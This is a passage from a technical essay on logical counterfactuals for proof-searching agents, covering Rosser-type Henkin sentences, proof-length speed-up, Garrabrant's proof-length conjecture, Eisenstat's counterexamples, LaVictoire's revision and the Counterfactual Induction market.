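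Now let A take the five only if P is Rosser-provable. To decide this, A can ask a halting oracle about a program that looks through the proofs in order and stops only if it finds P before not-P. PA proves P ↔ □ᴿP, so P is a Henkin sentence for Rosser provability. Löb's theorem no longer shows that A takes the five. There are three possibilities:

- PA proves P, and A takes the five.
- PA refutes P, and A takes the ten.
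- PA does neither, and A takes the ten.

Kurahashi (2014), in *Rosser-type Henkin sentences and local reflection principles*, points out that every sentence PA proves or refutes is a Henkin sentence of this kind. Whether there are also independent ones depends on the predicate. He constructs one predicate that has an independent Henkin sentence, and another for which a weak form of Löb's theorem holds: if PA proves □ᴿS → S, then PA proves or refutes S. With the second predicate, S cannot be independent, but A might still take either note.

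Adding an axiom can produce either of the other two outcomes. If P is added at the head of the list, A finds it first and takes the five, which makes P true. If not-P is added there instead, A takes the ten, which makes not-P true. In each case PA can prove the new axiom by tracing A's short run, so both systems have exactly the theorems of PA. This shows the dependence on order directly in an agent, without relying on an analogy with Rosser sentences.

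### How far new axioms can shorten proofs

Proof length, measured in symbols from here on unless stated otherwise, varies even more than order. No computable function of a sentence's length limits the length of its shortest proof in PA. If one did, a program could check all strings up to the limit and decide whether any given sentence is provable, which is impossible. *Upper-Bounding Proof Length with the Busy Beaver* (Lacerda, 2014) describes a valid limit, but it uses the busy beaver function, which no program can compute. An agent therefore can't avoid Slepnev's "magic constant" by calculating how far it has to search for each sentence.

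In 1936, Gödel announced that adding one more level of sets to a formal system, such as adding sets of numbers to a system about numbers, makes some proofs much shorter. For any computable function f, there are infinitely many sentences that both systems prove, but whose shortest proof in the original system is longer than f(n), where n is the length of the shortest proof in the extended one. Logicians call this speed-up. Gödel measured length in lines and gave no proof. Samuel Buss published the first known proof of the line-counting version in 1994.

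Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski showed in 1971 that adding a single axiom to a system can make some proofs much shorter. Their theorem applies to a system T and a sentence α if no algorithm can decide which sentences are provable in T plus not-α. For every computable function f, T then has a theorem whose shortest proof in T is longer than f(n), where n is the length of its shortest proof in T plus α.

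Let T be PA, and let α be "PA is consistent". The proof shows that if the speed-up had a computable bound, an undecidable system would be decidable.

1. PA plus "PA is inconsistent" is a consistent system, by the second incompleteness theorem. Like every consistent extension of PA with a checkable list of axioms, it is undecidable.
2. That system proves a sentence φ exactly when PA proves "PA is consistent, or φ".
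3. PA plus "PA is consistent" proves "PA is consistent, or φ" in two lines, whatever φ is. The first line is the new axiom and the second adds "or φ". The length of this proof is easy to calculate from φ.
4. Suppose that f limits the speed-up, and that f never decreases. If PA proves "PA is consistent, or φ", it has a proof no longer than f of the length in line 3.
5. A program could check all strings up to that length and so decide whether the system in line 1 proves φ. This is impossible, so f does not limit the speed-up.

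Taking f(n) to be 10ⁿ gives a sentence X whose shortest proof in PA has more than 10ⁿ symbols, although X has a proof of n symbols in PA plus "PA is consistent". Suppose n is 1,000, and let Y be "0 = 0 and 0 = 0 and 0 = 0 …", continued until it has 2,000 symbols. Any proof of Y has at least 2,000 symbols, but PA has one with far fewer than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. So Y has a shorter proof than X in PA but a longer one in the stronger system.

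Requiring a large gap between the two lengths doesn't prevent such reversals. For any computable gap, a faster-growing f and a longer Y give a pair whose proof lengths differ by more than the gap in both systems, with X's proof shorter in one system and Y's shorter in the other. An agent that acts on the shorter of the two proofs would therefore switch when its designer strengthened the system, and strengthening the system was the remedy for the modal UDT example. The theorem doesn't show that this would affect any particular decision, because X and Y are not action conditionals.

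The new axiom has to be one that PA can't prove. Adding finitely many theorems of PA as axioms shortens any proof by at most a fixed number of symbols, because a proof without them can begin by proving those theorems once. The planted axioms in the five-and-ten problem therefore shorten proofs by only a fixed amount, but that is enough to change which proof is shortest. Padding affects infinitely many sentences, so this limit doesn't apply to it.

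### Proofs that there is no short contradiction

PA can't prove its own consistency, but it can prove weaker statements of the form "no proof of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction", written Con(n).

Pavel Pudlák showed in 1986 that PA has much shorter proofs of Con(n), whose length in symbols grows polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of n. PA can't define truth for all its sentences, but it can define truth for sentences up to a given size. It can then show that every line of a proof of up to n symbols is true, which rules out a contradiction.

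But the proofs can't be extremely short. Harvey Friedman, in unpublished work of 1979, and Pudlák independently showed that there is some ε greater than 0 such that every proof of Con(n) has at least nᵋ symbols once n is large. In 1987 Pudlák sharpened the bounds for a broad class of systems with finitely many axioms, showing that the shortest proof has at least a constant times n/(log n)² symbols and at most a constant times n.

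These statements give an example of speed-up. PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent" proves Con(n) by applying that axiom to the number n, so the proof needs only about log n symbols plus a fixed amount. For n = 10¹⁰⁰, this is a few hundred symbols plus the fixed amount, while PA alone would need at least 10⁵⁰ symbols if ε were ½.

The bounds matter for agents with a limit on proof length. The mirrored argument in the five-and-ten problem, which would have the simple agent take the ten, fails because PA can't prove its own consistency. With a limit of k symbols, the argument needs only Con(n) for an n a little over 2k, which PA can prove for each k. The argument still fails, because bounded Löb's theorem requires one proof that covers every k, and such a proof would establish that PA is consistent.

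According to Monroe's *Ruling Out Short Proofs of Unprovable Sentences is Hard* (2023), Friedman and Pudlák first conjectured that a system couldn't efficiently prove its own Con(n), the statement that it has no proof of a contradiction within n symbols. After Pudlák refuted this, the conjecture became that for every consistent system S there is a stronger system T for which S can't prove Con(n) in a number of symbols polynomial in n. This version is still open, but Monroe and, independently, Pudlák showed that if it is true, then S can't efficiently rule out short proofs in T of any sentence that T doesn't prove.

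A designer who wants to prove that an agent will never find a certain short proof faces a similar task. But Monroe's theorem is about sentences that have no proof, whereas a spurious conditional often has one, and the designer has to show that the proof is long.

### What stays the same between proof formats

Changing the proof system affects proof length least in propositional logic, which deals only with connectives such as "and", "or" and "not". Textbooks present this logic with different axioms and rules. A Frege system has a finite number of axiom patterns and rules, which together can derive everything that follows logically. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow showed in the 1970s that proof lengths in any two Frege systems differ at most polynomially, meaning that a proof of n symbols in one can be converted into a proof in the other whose length is at most a fixed power of n.

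The translation replaces each use of a rule in the first system with a copy of a fixed derivation of that rule in the second, with the right formulas filled in. Systems with different connectives are also polynomially related, though this is harder to prove.

Proof lengths can differ much more between systems of different types. Resolution, a method common in automated theorem proving, repeatedly combines pairs of simple "or" statements. The pigeonhole principle states that n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only n holes. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution needs exponentially long proofs of this principle, and Buss showed in 1987 that Frege systems have proofs of polynomial length. In first-order logic, which PA uses, proof lengths in the usual formats are also within a polynomial of one another as long as the formats allow lemmas. Forbidding lemmas can lengthen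 proofs by a tower of exponentials.

Polynomial agreement is too coarse for an agent that acts on the shorter of two proofs, because one extra line can reverse their order. It is also too coarse for the stricter test, which accepts a conditional with a proof of L symbols only if its shortest refutation (a proof that the agent doesn't take the action) has at least 10ᴸ symbols. Suppose L is 20 and the shortest refutation has 10²⁵ symbols, so the conditional passes. In a format that doubles the length of every proof, L becomes 40 and the shortest refutation has 2 × 10²⁵ symbols. The test now requires 10⁴⁰, so the same conditional fails.

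When there is a separate decision problem for each number k, the proof lengths have rates of growth. If the length of the refutations grows faster than every power of the length of the conditionals' proofs in one format, it also does so in any format that differs only polynomially. But an agent facing a single decision can't use this test, because it has only one pair of lengths to compare.

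## The conjecture that short proofs mark genuine counterfactuals

AlephNeil's test compares the proof of a conditional with a refutation of its first half. At a workshop on decision theory in May 2015, Scott Garrabrant proposed comparing two rival conditionals instead. His conjecture was:

If "if P then Q" has a much shorter proof than "if P then not-Q", then Q is a genuine counterfactual consequence of P.

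Most people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's workshop expected the conjecture to be false. They began calling it "the Trolljecture" after many failed attempts to find a good counterexample.

The usual spurious conditionals don't refute the conjecture. When PA has a short proof that A doesn't take the ten, both "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" and "if A() = 10 then U() ≠ 0" have short proofs, because both are vacuously true. Neither proof is much shorter than the other, so the conjecture doesn't apply. A counterexample needs a misleading conditional with a short proof that doesn't also give a short refutation of its antecedent.

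### What Garrabrant left informal

Garrabrant deliberately left three terms in the conjecture undefined.

The first is "genuine counterfactual consequence" (he wrote "legitimate"). He had no formal definition, which would solve many open problems in decision theory, so he gave examples. In Newcomb's problem, "the second box is empty" is a genuine consequence of "I take both boxes", even for a player who takes only one. His other example uses a logic puzzle called 3SAT. If 3SAT has a fast algorithm, then so does every problem in the large class NP, which would mean that P = NP. Whether or not P = NP is true, "P = NP" is a genuine consequence of "3SAT has a fast algorithm" and "P ≠ NP" is not.

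The second is "much shorter". If the conjecture only has to hold for some computable function f, where a proof of length n counts as much shorter than any proof longer than f(n), then no single pair of sentences could refute it, because somebody could always choose a faster-growing f. Garrabrant suggested reading "much shorter" as "half as long" until someone found a counterexample.

The third is "the length of the shortest proof", which depends on the proof system. Garrabrant named no system because he wanted to rule out counterexamples that rely on the weakness of PA. In these, "if P then not-Q" has no proof in PA but has a very short one in a stronger system, and that short proof is why people think Q isn't a genuine consequence.

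The conjecture gives only a sufficient condition for a genuine consequence, so it may not settle cases where people have a clear intuition. A commenter's example starts from the false equation 52 × 63 = 3126. If it were true, one would expect 51 × 63 to be 63 less, or 3063. But PA also has a short proof that 51 × 63 is not 3063, so the conjecture doesn't favor either answer.

### Eisenstat's first counterexample

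Sam Eisenstat soon found a counterexample that used modal UDT. He gives a simpler version in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, with these two programs:

- U returns 5 if A() ≠ 1. If A() = 1, it returns 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise.
- A returns 1 if PA proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 10". Otherwise it returns 2.

A searches only for a proof that action 1 yields 10. If it finds none, it doesn't need to look for another proof, because action 2 always yields 5.

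PA proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 0". The argument, working inside PA, is:

1. Suppose A() = 1.
2. By A's code, its search succeeded, so PA proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 10".
3. PA can verify that this proof exists and that A responds to it by taking action 1. So PA proves A() = 1.
4. From lines 2 and 3, PA proves U() = 10.
5. U returns 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
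6. By the second incompleteness theorem, which PA can prove about itself, PA is inconsistent.
7. So U() = 0.

Eisenstat's own proof is slightly different. He adds "A() = 1 and U() ≠ 0" to PA as an axiom and shows that the resulting theory proves its own consistency, so it must be inconsistent.

PA doesn't prove the opposite conditional, "if A() = 1 then U() ≠ 0". In a model of PA where "PA is inconsistent" is true, A's search succeeds, A takes action 1 and U returns 0, so the opposite conditional is false there. The same model shows that PA can't prove A() ≠ 1, so PA can't prove that the misleading conditional is vacuous.

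A therefore takes action 2 and gets 5. Since PA is consistent, one would expect A to have gotten 10 if it had taken action 1. The conjecture implies that A would have gotten 0, because there is a proof that action 1 leads to 0 and no proof that it leads to 10. It also implies that PA would have been inconsistent. Eisenstat grants that someone might be unsure about this case and give some probability to both outcomes, but he finds it surprising that an account of counterfactuals would be certain of the less intuitive one.

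This looks like the kind of counterexample Garrabrant wanted to rule out. In PA plus "PA is consistent", the conditional "if A() = 1 then U() = 10" follows from a few lines of U's code. But, as in the modal UDT example, the failure returns if A and U both refer to the stronger system. One would therefore have to choose the proof system after seeing the two programs.

### The version with a limit on proof length

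One could also object that a conditional with no proof has no proof length to compare. Eisenstat answers this by limiting A's search to proofs of up to n symbols.

The misleading conditional still has a short proof. The proof uses the same seven steps above for every n, so its length grows only like log n, as with the proofs in bounded Löb's theorem.

The genuine conditional, "if A() = 1 then U() = 10", has no proof within A's limit. If it had one, A would find it and take action 1, and PA would prove both that U returns 10 and that it returns 0. PA proves the genuine conditional only with a longer proof, such as one that traces A's whole search and shows that A returns 2. So both conditionals have proofs, but the proof of the misleading one is far shorter.

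No computable standard for "much shorter" would help. For any computable function f, A could calculate its limit as f(k), with only the number k written in its code. The length of the misleading proof then grows like log k, while the genuine proof must be longer than f(k).

### Reasoning from an action back to its cause

Eisenstat blames the second step of the proof, which goes from "A takes action 1" to "A's search succeeded". The step is logically valid, but it reasons from an effect (the action) back to its cause (the search).

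Causal models avoid this by surgery on a Bayesian network, which represents causes as arrows between variables. One sets a variable to a new value and cuts the arrows leading into it, so that the change can spread only to the variable's effects. For example, a barometer may fall before a storm, but forcing its needle down doesn't bring the storm. Eisenstat argues that logic has no good equivalent of this surgery yet.

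A commenter partially defended the conjecture's answer by suggesting that the agent may be reasoning consistently when it thinks that freely choosing action 1 would make PA inconsistent, though the commenter mostly didn't believe this. Eisenstat had considered a similar idea, that a counterfactual depends on what the reasoner knows. We know that PA is consistent whatever the agent does, but PA can't prove its own consistency, so an agent that reasons in PA might think that it controls whether PA is consistent.

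He had a good reason to doubt this explanation too. Ignorance about PA's consistency should leave the payoff of action 1 open, but PA proves that the payoff is 0. This amounts to a definite and unexpected causal link between the action and PA's consistency.

While the conjecture still looked plausible, people also tried to interpret it in terms of causal networks. Eisenstat recalls in a discussion attached to *A new proposal for logical counterfactuals* that this didn't quite work. One attempt used three axioms for causal counterfactuals that David Galles and Judea Pearl published in 1998. It ignored proof length and translated "if x held, y would hold" as "PA proves that if x then y".

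- Effectiveness: if x held, x would hold. PA proves "if x then x", so this is satisfied.
- Composition: if w would hold given x, then assuming w as well as x makes no difference to what else would hold. This is also satisfied.
- Reversibility: if y would hold given x and w, and w would hold given x and y, then y would hold given x alone. This can fail.

For example, let x be 0 = 0, let w be "PA is consistent", and let y be Gödel's sentence "I am not provable". PA proves that w and y are equivalent, but it can't prove y from x alone. This failure of reversibility may not be a serious defect. One reader pointed out that a causal loop could have two stable states, and then reversibility would fail for ordinary causes too.

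### LaVictoire's revision

Patrick LaVictoire revived the conjecture after talking with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell at a later workshop. In *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, he measures proofs from a set of axioms that may be inconsistent. The distance d(Q) is the length of the shortest proof of Q from those axioms, or infinity if there is none. The value of Q is

v(Q) = d(not-Q) / (d(Q) + d(not-Q)),

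and LaVictoire interprets it as the probability of Q in the counterfactual that the axioms describe. If Q has a proof of 100 symbols and not-Q has one of 9,900, then v(Q) is 0.99. The values of Q and not-Q always add up to 1. If the axioms prove Q and don't prove not-Q, then d(not-Q) is infinite and v(Q) counts as 1. If they prove neither, the formula is undefined, though cutting off the search at a finite length would give ½.

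Inconsistent axioms are the interesting case, because a false premise about an agent's action usually contradicts something provable. In Eisenstat's example, LaVictoire takes the axioms of PA, "PA is consistent" and A() = 1. These are inconsistent, since PA proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 0" and U returns 0 for action 1 only if PA is inconsistent. But U() = 10 has a very short proof from U's code and the last two axioms. As far as LaVictoire can see, any proof that U() ≠ 10 has to go through the second incompleteness theorem, making it much longer. So v(U() = 10) is close to 1, which is the intuitive answer.

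That answer still depends on the proof system. PA proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 0", so adding this sentence as an axiom would produce no new theorems. U() = 0 would then follow in a single step, while the proof of U() = 10 would still require working through U's code. The value of U() = 10 would probably fall below ½.

LaVictoire's new conjecture covers only agents and universes that provability logic can express. One starts with PA, adds stronger and stronger consistency axioms until the system settles what both programs do, and then adds the premise that the agent takes action a. Under the conjecture, if "U() = u" has a short proof from the resulting axioms and "U() ≠ u" has none of comparable length, then u is the only payoff that meets this condition, and it is the correct counterfactual payoff. The conjecture concerns the judgment of an outside observer. LaVictoire made no claim about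 an agent that chose its actions by these values, and provability logic couldn't express such an agent.

### Where the values don't add up

LaVictoire's values behave like probabilities only approximately. Suppose that the shortest proof of a contradiction has 300 symbols, and that Q and R each have an unrelated proof of 100 symbols. Anything else takes about 300 symbols, because the quickest way to prove it is to derive the contradiction first. Ignoring a few extra symbols, the values are:

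| Sentence | Shortest proof | Shortest proof of its negation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 100 | 300 | 0.75 |
| Q and R | 200 | 300 | 0.6 |
| Q and not-R | 300 | 100 | 0.25 |

Q is true exactly when one of the other two sentences is true, and they can't both be true. Their probabilities would therefore add up to the probability of Q, but their values add up to 0.85, while the value of Q is 0.75. The error nearly vanishes when the contradiction is 10,000 symbols away instead of 300, since the sum and the value of Q are then both about 0.99. LaVictoire noticed that sentences with an easily provable relation could still have inconsistent values, and he didn't know whether this would break the new conjecture.

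The length of the shortest proof of a contradiction also limits how extreme a value can be. If that proof has L symbols, every sentence has a proof of about L symbols, so no value comes closer to 0 or 1 than roughly 1/L. LaVictoire thinks this could be an advantage. A mathematician can reason fairly confidently about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, presumably because refuting that assumption takes a very long proof. It is much harder to imagine mathematics in which a simple sum has a different answer. As a counterexample, he notes that mathematicians reasoned mostly coherently in naive set theory before Russell's paradox, although a contradiction was only a few lines away.

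### Eisenstat's second counterexample

LaVictoire later added a note that his version fails too, because of another counterexample by Eisenstat. In the discussion attached to *A new proposal for logical counterfactuals*, Eisenstat says there was "nothing deep" about this counterexample, since it is easy to generate statements that are difficult to evaluate. The following construction uses that idea, though Eisenstat's may differ in the details.

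Let X be the sentence "program P returns 1", where P is a very long computation that returns either 0 or 1. In fact P returns 0, but nobody can establish this without doing roughly the whole computation.

- A takes action 1 if PA proves X, and otherwise takes action 2.
- U pays 5 for action 2. For action 1, it pays 10 if X is true and 0 if X is false.

X is false, so PA doesn't prove it and A takes action 2. If A had taken action 1, P would still have returned 0, so the intuitive payoff of action 1 is 0.

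LaVictoire's method adds "PA is consistent" and A() = 1 to PA. U() = 10 then has a short proof:

1. A() = 1, so PA proves X.
2. If X were false, PA would also prove not-X, by tracing the run of P.
3. PA is consistent, so X is true.
4. U pays 10.

Step 2 states in general terms that PA could trace P, so the proof doesn't contain the run of P. A proof of U() ≠ 10 can't leave out the run in this way, because it has to establish that P returns 0, either directly or on the way to a contradiction. If the short proof has 1,000 symbols and the long one has a billion, then v(U() = 10) is 0.999999, so the method assigns near certainty to the wrong answer.

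The faulty step is again the inference from the action back to its cause. In the first counterexample, deriving the wrong payoff from this inference also required the second incompleteness theorem, which made the proof long enough for LaVictoire's method to discount it. Here the derivation takes only a few steps.

A commenter on the counterexample first thought that 10 was the right answer after all, but then had doubts, because reasoning backwards from an action was what had broken the original conjecture. But some backward reasoning seems necessary. Suppose a second program, B, with different code, also takes action 1 exactly when PA proves X. If A had taken action 1, one would presumably expect B to take it too. The only link between them is the provability of X, so a rule against all reasoning from actions to their causes would block this inference. An acceptable rule would have to let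 one infer from A's action that PA proves X, but not that X is true.

The same commenter considered replacing every copy of A's code in U with a fixed action, and saw that this would miss programs like B. One might try to catch them by first rewriting U as any program that PA proves equivalent to it. This is too permissive. Suppose that A takes the five in the five-and-ten problem, and that PA proves it. Then for any number x, U is provably equivalent to a program that returns

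5 + x(A() − 5),

because the second term is 0. Replacing A() with 10 gives 5 + 5x. Taking the ten then appears to pay 0 if x is −1 and 1,000 if x is 199. The counterfactual payoff can be anything, as it can with a vacuous conditional.

### Whether logical facts have an order

Blocking backward reasoning requires some order among logical facts, so that a change to one affects only those that come later. *A new proposal for logical counterfactuals* uses proof length as a kind of time, so a sentence with a proof of length k becomes available at time k. The proposal then "censors" deductions from axioms that may be inconsistent, to keep the results consistent.

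Eisenstat agreed that this made intuitive sense for his first counterexample but was pessimistic about a general definition. If the order is an objective fact about mathematics, it should determine whether 417 × 596 = 248,532 comes before or after 251 × 622 = 156,122, which he found absurd. He also tried putting the agent's decision first and everything else after it. This works wherever an ordinary proof-searching agent works, but it fails on his counterexample because it treats whatever provably follows from an action as an effect of that action.

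Daniel Satanove argued in the same discussion that proof length isn't the only possible way to order theorems. The method would probably work just as well if every proof of a statement of the form a + b = c were delayed by one step. This delay is a mild version of the padding that defeats AlephNeil's test. Satanove concluded that the order should describe how a particular agent learns theorems.

Eisenstat saw a difficulty with that too. In a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, the agent can see whether the million is there before it chooses, but it still has to consider what would have happened if the contents had been different. An order based on what the agent learns first would treat the contents as settled. He thought a satisfactory subjective order would need a richer idea of what an agent is.

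### Counterfactual Induction

The most developed attempt to use proof lengths is *Counterfactual Induction*, which modifies the logical inductor, the market in which traders bet on logical sentences. A standard logical inductor gives unreliable conditional probabilities when the condition is almost certainly false. The inductor may learn to give a whole series of false sentences tiny probabilities long before it could disprove them, and traders can then manipulate probabilities conditional on those sentences very cheaply. The post also argues that people think about hypothetical cases by imagining them, as when someone imagines a shortage of Estonian lumber to work out what it would do to the price of pencils, rather than by dividing one probability by another.

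The new market sets separate prices for each counterfactual, which is a finite collection C of sentences. C may be inconsistent, as long as propositional logic alone can't expose the contradiction. The first idea for the value of a sentence Q in C is the ratio

(shortest contradiction from C and Q) / (shortest contradiction from C alone).

If a contradiction can be proved from C in a million symbols, and adding Q reduces this to a thousand, Q gets a value of 0.001. The value is low because Q fits badly with C.

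This ratio fails for sentences that have little to do with C. Adding Q doesn't bring the contradiction any closer, and neither does adding not-Q, so both get a value of 1. The post therefore uses the ratio only as an upper limit. It allows any function V that meets five conditions:

- V(Q) is no greater than the ratio. (The final version of the ratio replaces "from C alone" with the shortest contradiction from C plus any sentence that follows from C by propositional logic.)
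- Sentences that C makes equivalent by propositional logic have the same value.
- V(Q) + V(not-Q) = 1.
- The sentences of C, joined by "and", have a value of 1.
- V(Q or R) is at most V(Q) + V(R).

The first and third conditions could conflict if the upper limits for Q and not-Q added up to less than 1. To prevent this, the post counts length so that if C and Q lead to a contradiction in L symbols, and C and R lead to one in M symbols, then C and "Q or R" must lead to one in L + M symbols. Since "Q or not-Q" adds nothing to C, the two limits then add up to at least 1.

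A commenter worried that the denominator would always be tiny, because an inconsistent C implies a contradiction, which could be added to C. The reply was that only consequences by propositional logic count, and propositional logic can't derive the contradiction from C.

### What the theorem establishes

*Counterfactual Induction Algorithm Sketch Fixpoint Proof* shows how the market can set its prices. A trader who bets against a sentence Q earns its price minus its value, P(Q) − V(Q). The paper proves that, for any continuous betting strategy that combines all the traders, there are prices at which the combined bet makes no profit under any function V that meets the last four conditions. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for showing that a market has an equilibrium. A computer can find good enough prices by brute force.

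The prices must also be monotone, so if Q implies R by propositional logic, given C, then R's price must be at least Q's. V is itself monotone, which follows from the last four conditions. If Q implies R, given C, then "not-Q or R" is equivalent to C, given C, so its value is 1. By the last condition, V(not-Q) + V(R) is at least 1. Since V(not-Q) is 1 − V(Q), V(R) is at least V(Q). This makes the theorem easier to prove than the posts suggest. The first post states that V needn't be monotone, and *Counterfactual Induction Lemma 4* gives a long proof to work around that.

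A more important open question is whether any function V meets all five conditions. The algorithm assumes that one does, but the first post claims only that some function meets the first four. If no function met all five, the market could not calculate how much a trader could lose. The long proof of the lemma may help, because its method starts with a function that can break the third condition and lowers its values until the condition holds. The proof-length limits seem to provide a suitable starting function.

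### What the values give up

The last condition is weaker than the corresponding rule for probabilities. When Q and R can't both be true, the probability of "Q or R" equals the sum of their probabilities, but the value of "Q or R" can be less than the sum of their values.

*Counterfactual Induction* illustrates this with four events, exactly one of which must happen. V can give a value of ½ to each event, each pair and each group of three. Suppose the market's prices were ordinary probabilities, and a trader bet against all four statements of the form "one of these three events happens". Each event appears in three of the statements, so the statements' prices would add up to 3, while their values add up to 2. The trader would make a sure profit of 1, so the market can't always use probabilities as prices.

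This makes the values awkward to use in decisions. If the four events have payoffs of 0, 5, 10 and 15, and each has a value of ½, the values add up to 2, and the usual calculation gives an expected payoff of 15, as if the best result were certain. Dividing by 2 gives 7.5, but the five conditions don't justify that correction.

The values also depend on the proof system, though less than some earlier tests do. If C is consistent, a sentence that C refutes gets a value of 0 in every format. Doubling the length of every proof doesn't change the ratios, though it can reverse the result of the test that requires a gap of 10ᴸ. But a format that squares every length turns a ratio of 0.1 into 0.01, and adding a well-chosen theorem as an axiom can shorten one proof but not another. These changes affect the values only when C is inconsistent, but the method was designed for that case.

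Eisenstat's second counterexample applies here too. Let C contain "PA is consistent", A() = 1, and the axioms of PA used in the short proof. That proof derives U() = 10, so adding U() ≠ 10 to C produces a contradiction in about 1,000 symbols. Deriving a contradiction from C alone takes about a billion. The value of U() ≠ 10 is then at most about 0.000001, so the value of U() = 10 is at least about 0.999999. A better kind of probability doesn't correct the answer, because the proof lengths already favor the wrong payoff.

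### Approaches that don't compare lengths

Benson-Tilsen describes an inductor that evaluates counterfactuals without using proof lengths. Each trader receives a possible action as an extra input, and the inductor keeps a separate set of beliefs for each action. The agent then takes the action with the highest expected payoff under the beliefs for that action. The difficulty is then in learning those beliefs, because the agent never observes the payoff of an action it doesn't take.

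Demski's proposal to separate expectations from logical consequences also does not use proof lengths. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he wrote that he had regarded the problem as "mostly settled" for about a year, provided some of the mathematics worked out.

Another unfinished proposal tries to perform Eisenstat's missing surgery on proofs themselves. It treats every sentence as a point in a network and every one-step inference as a link, so that a proof is a path from a basic truth to the sentence. To suppose that a provable sentence is false, one picks a set of sentences that every path to it must pass through, reverses some of the sentences in that set, blocks the inferences that would restore them, and follows the remaining links. A single sentence usually has many such sets, which can give different answers, and the proposal has no rule for choosing among them.
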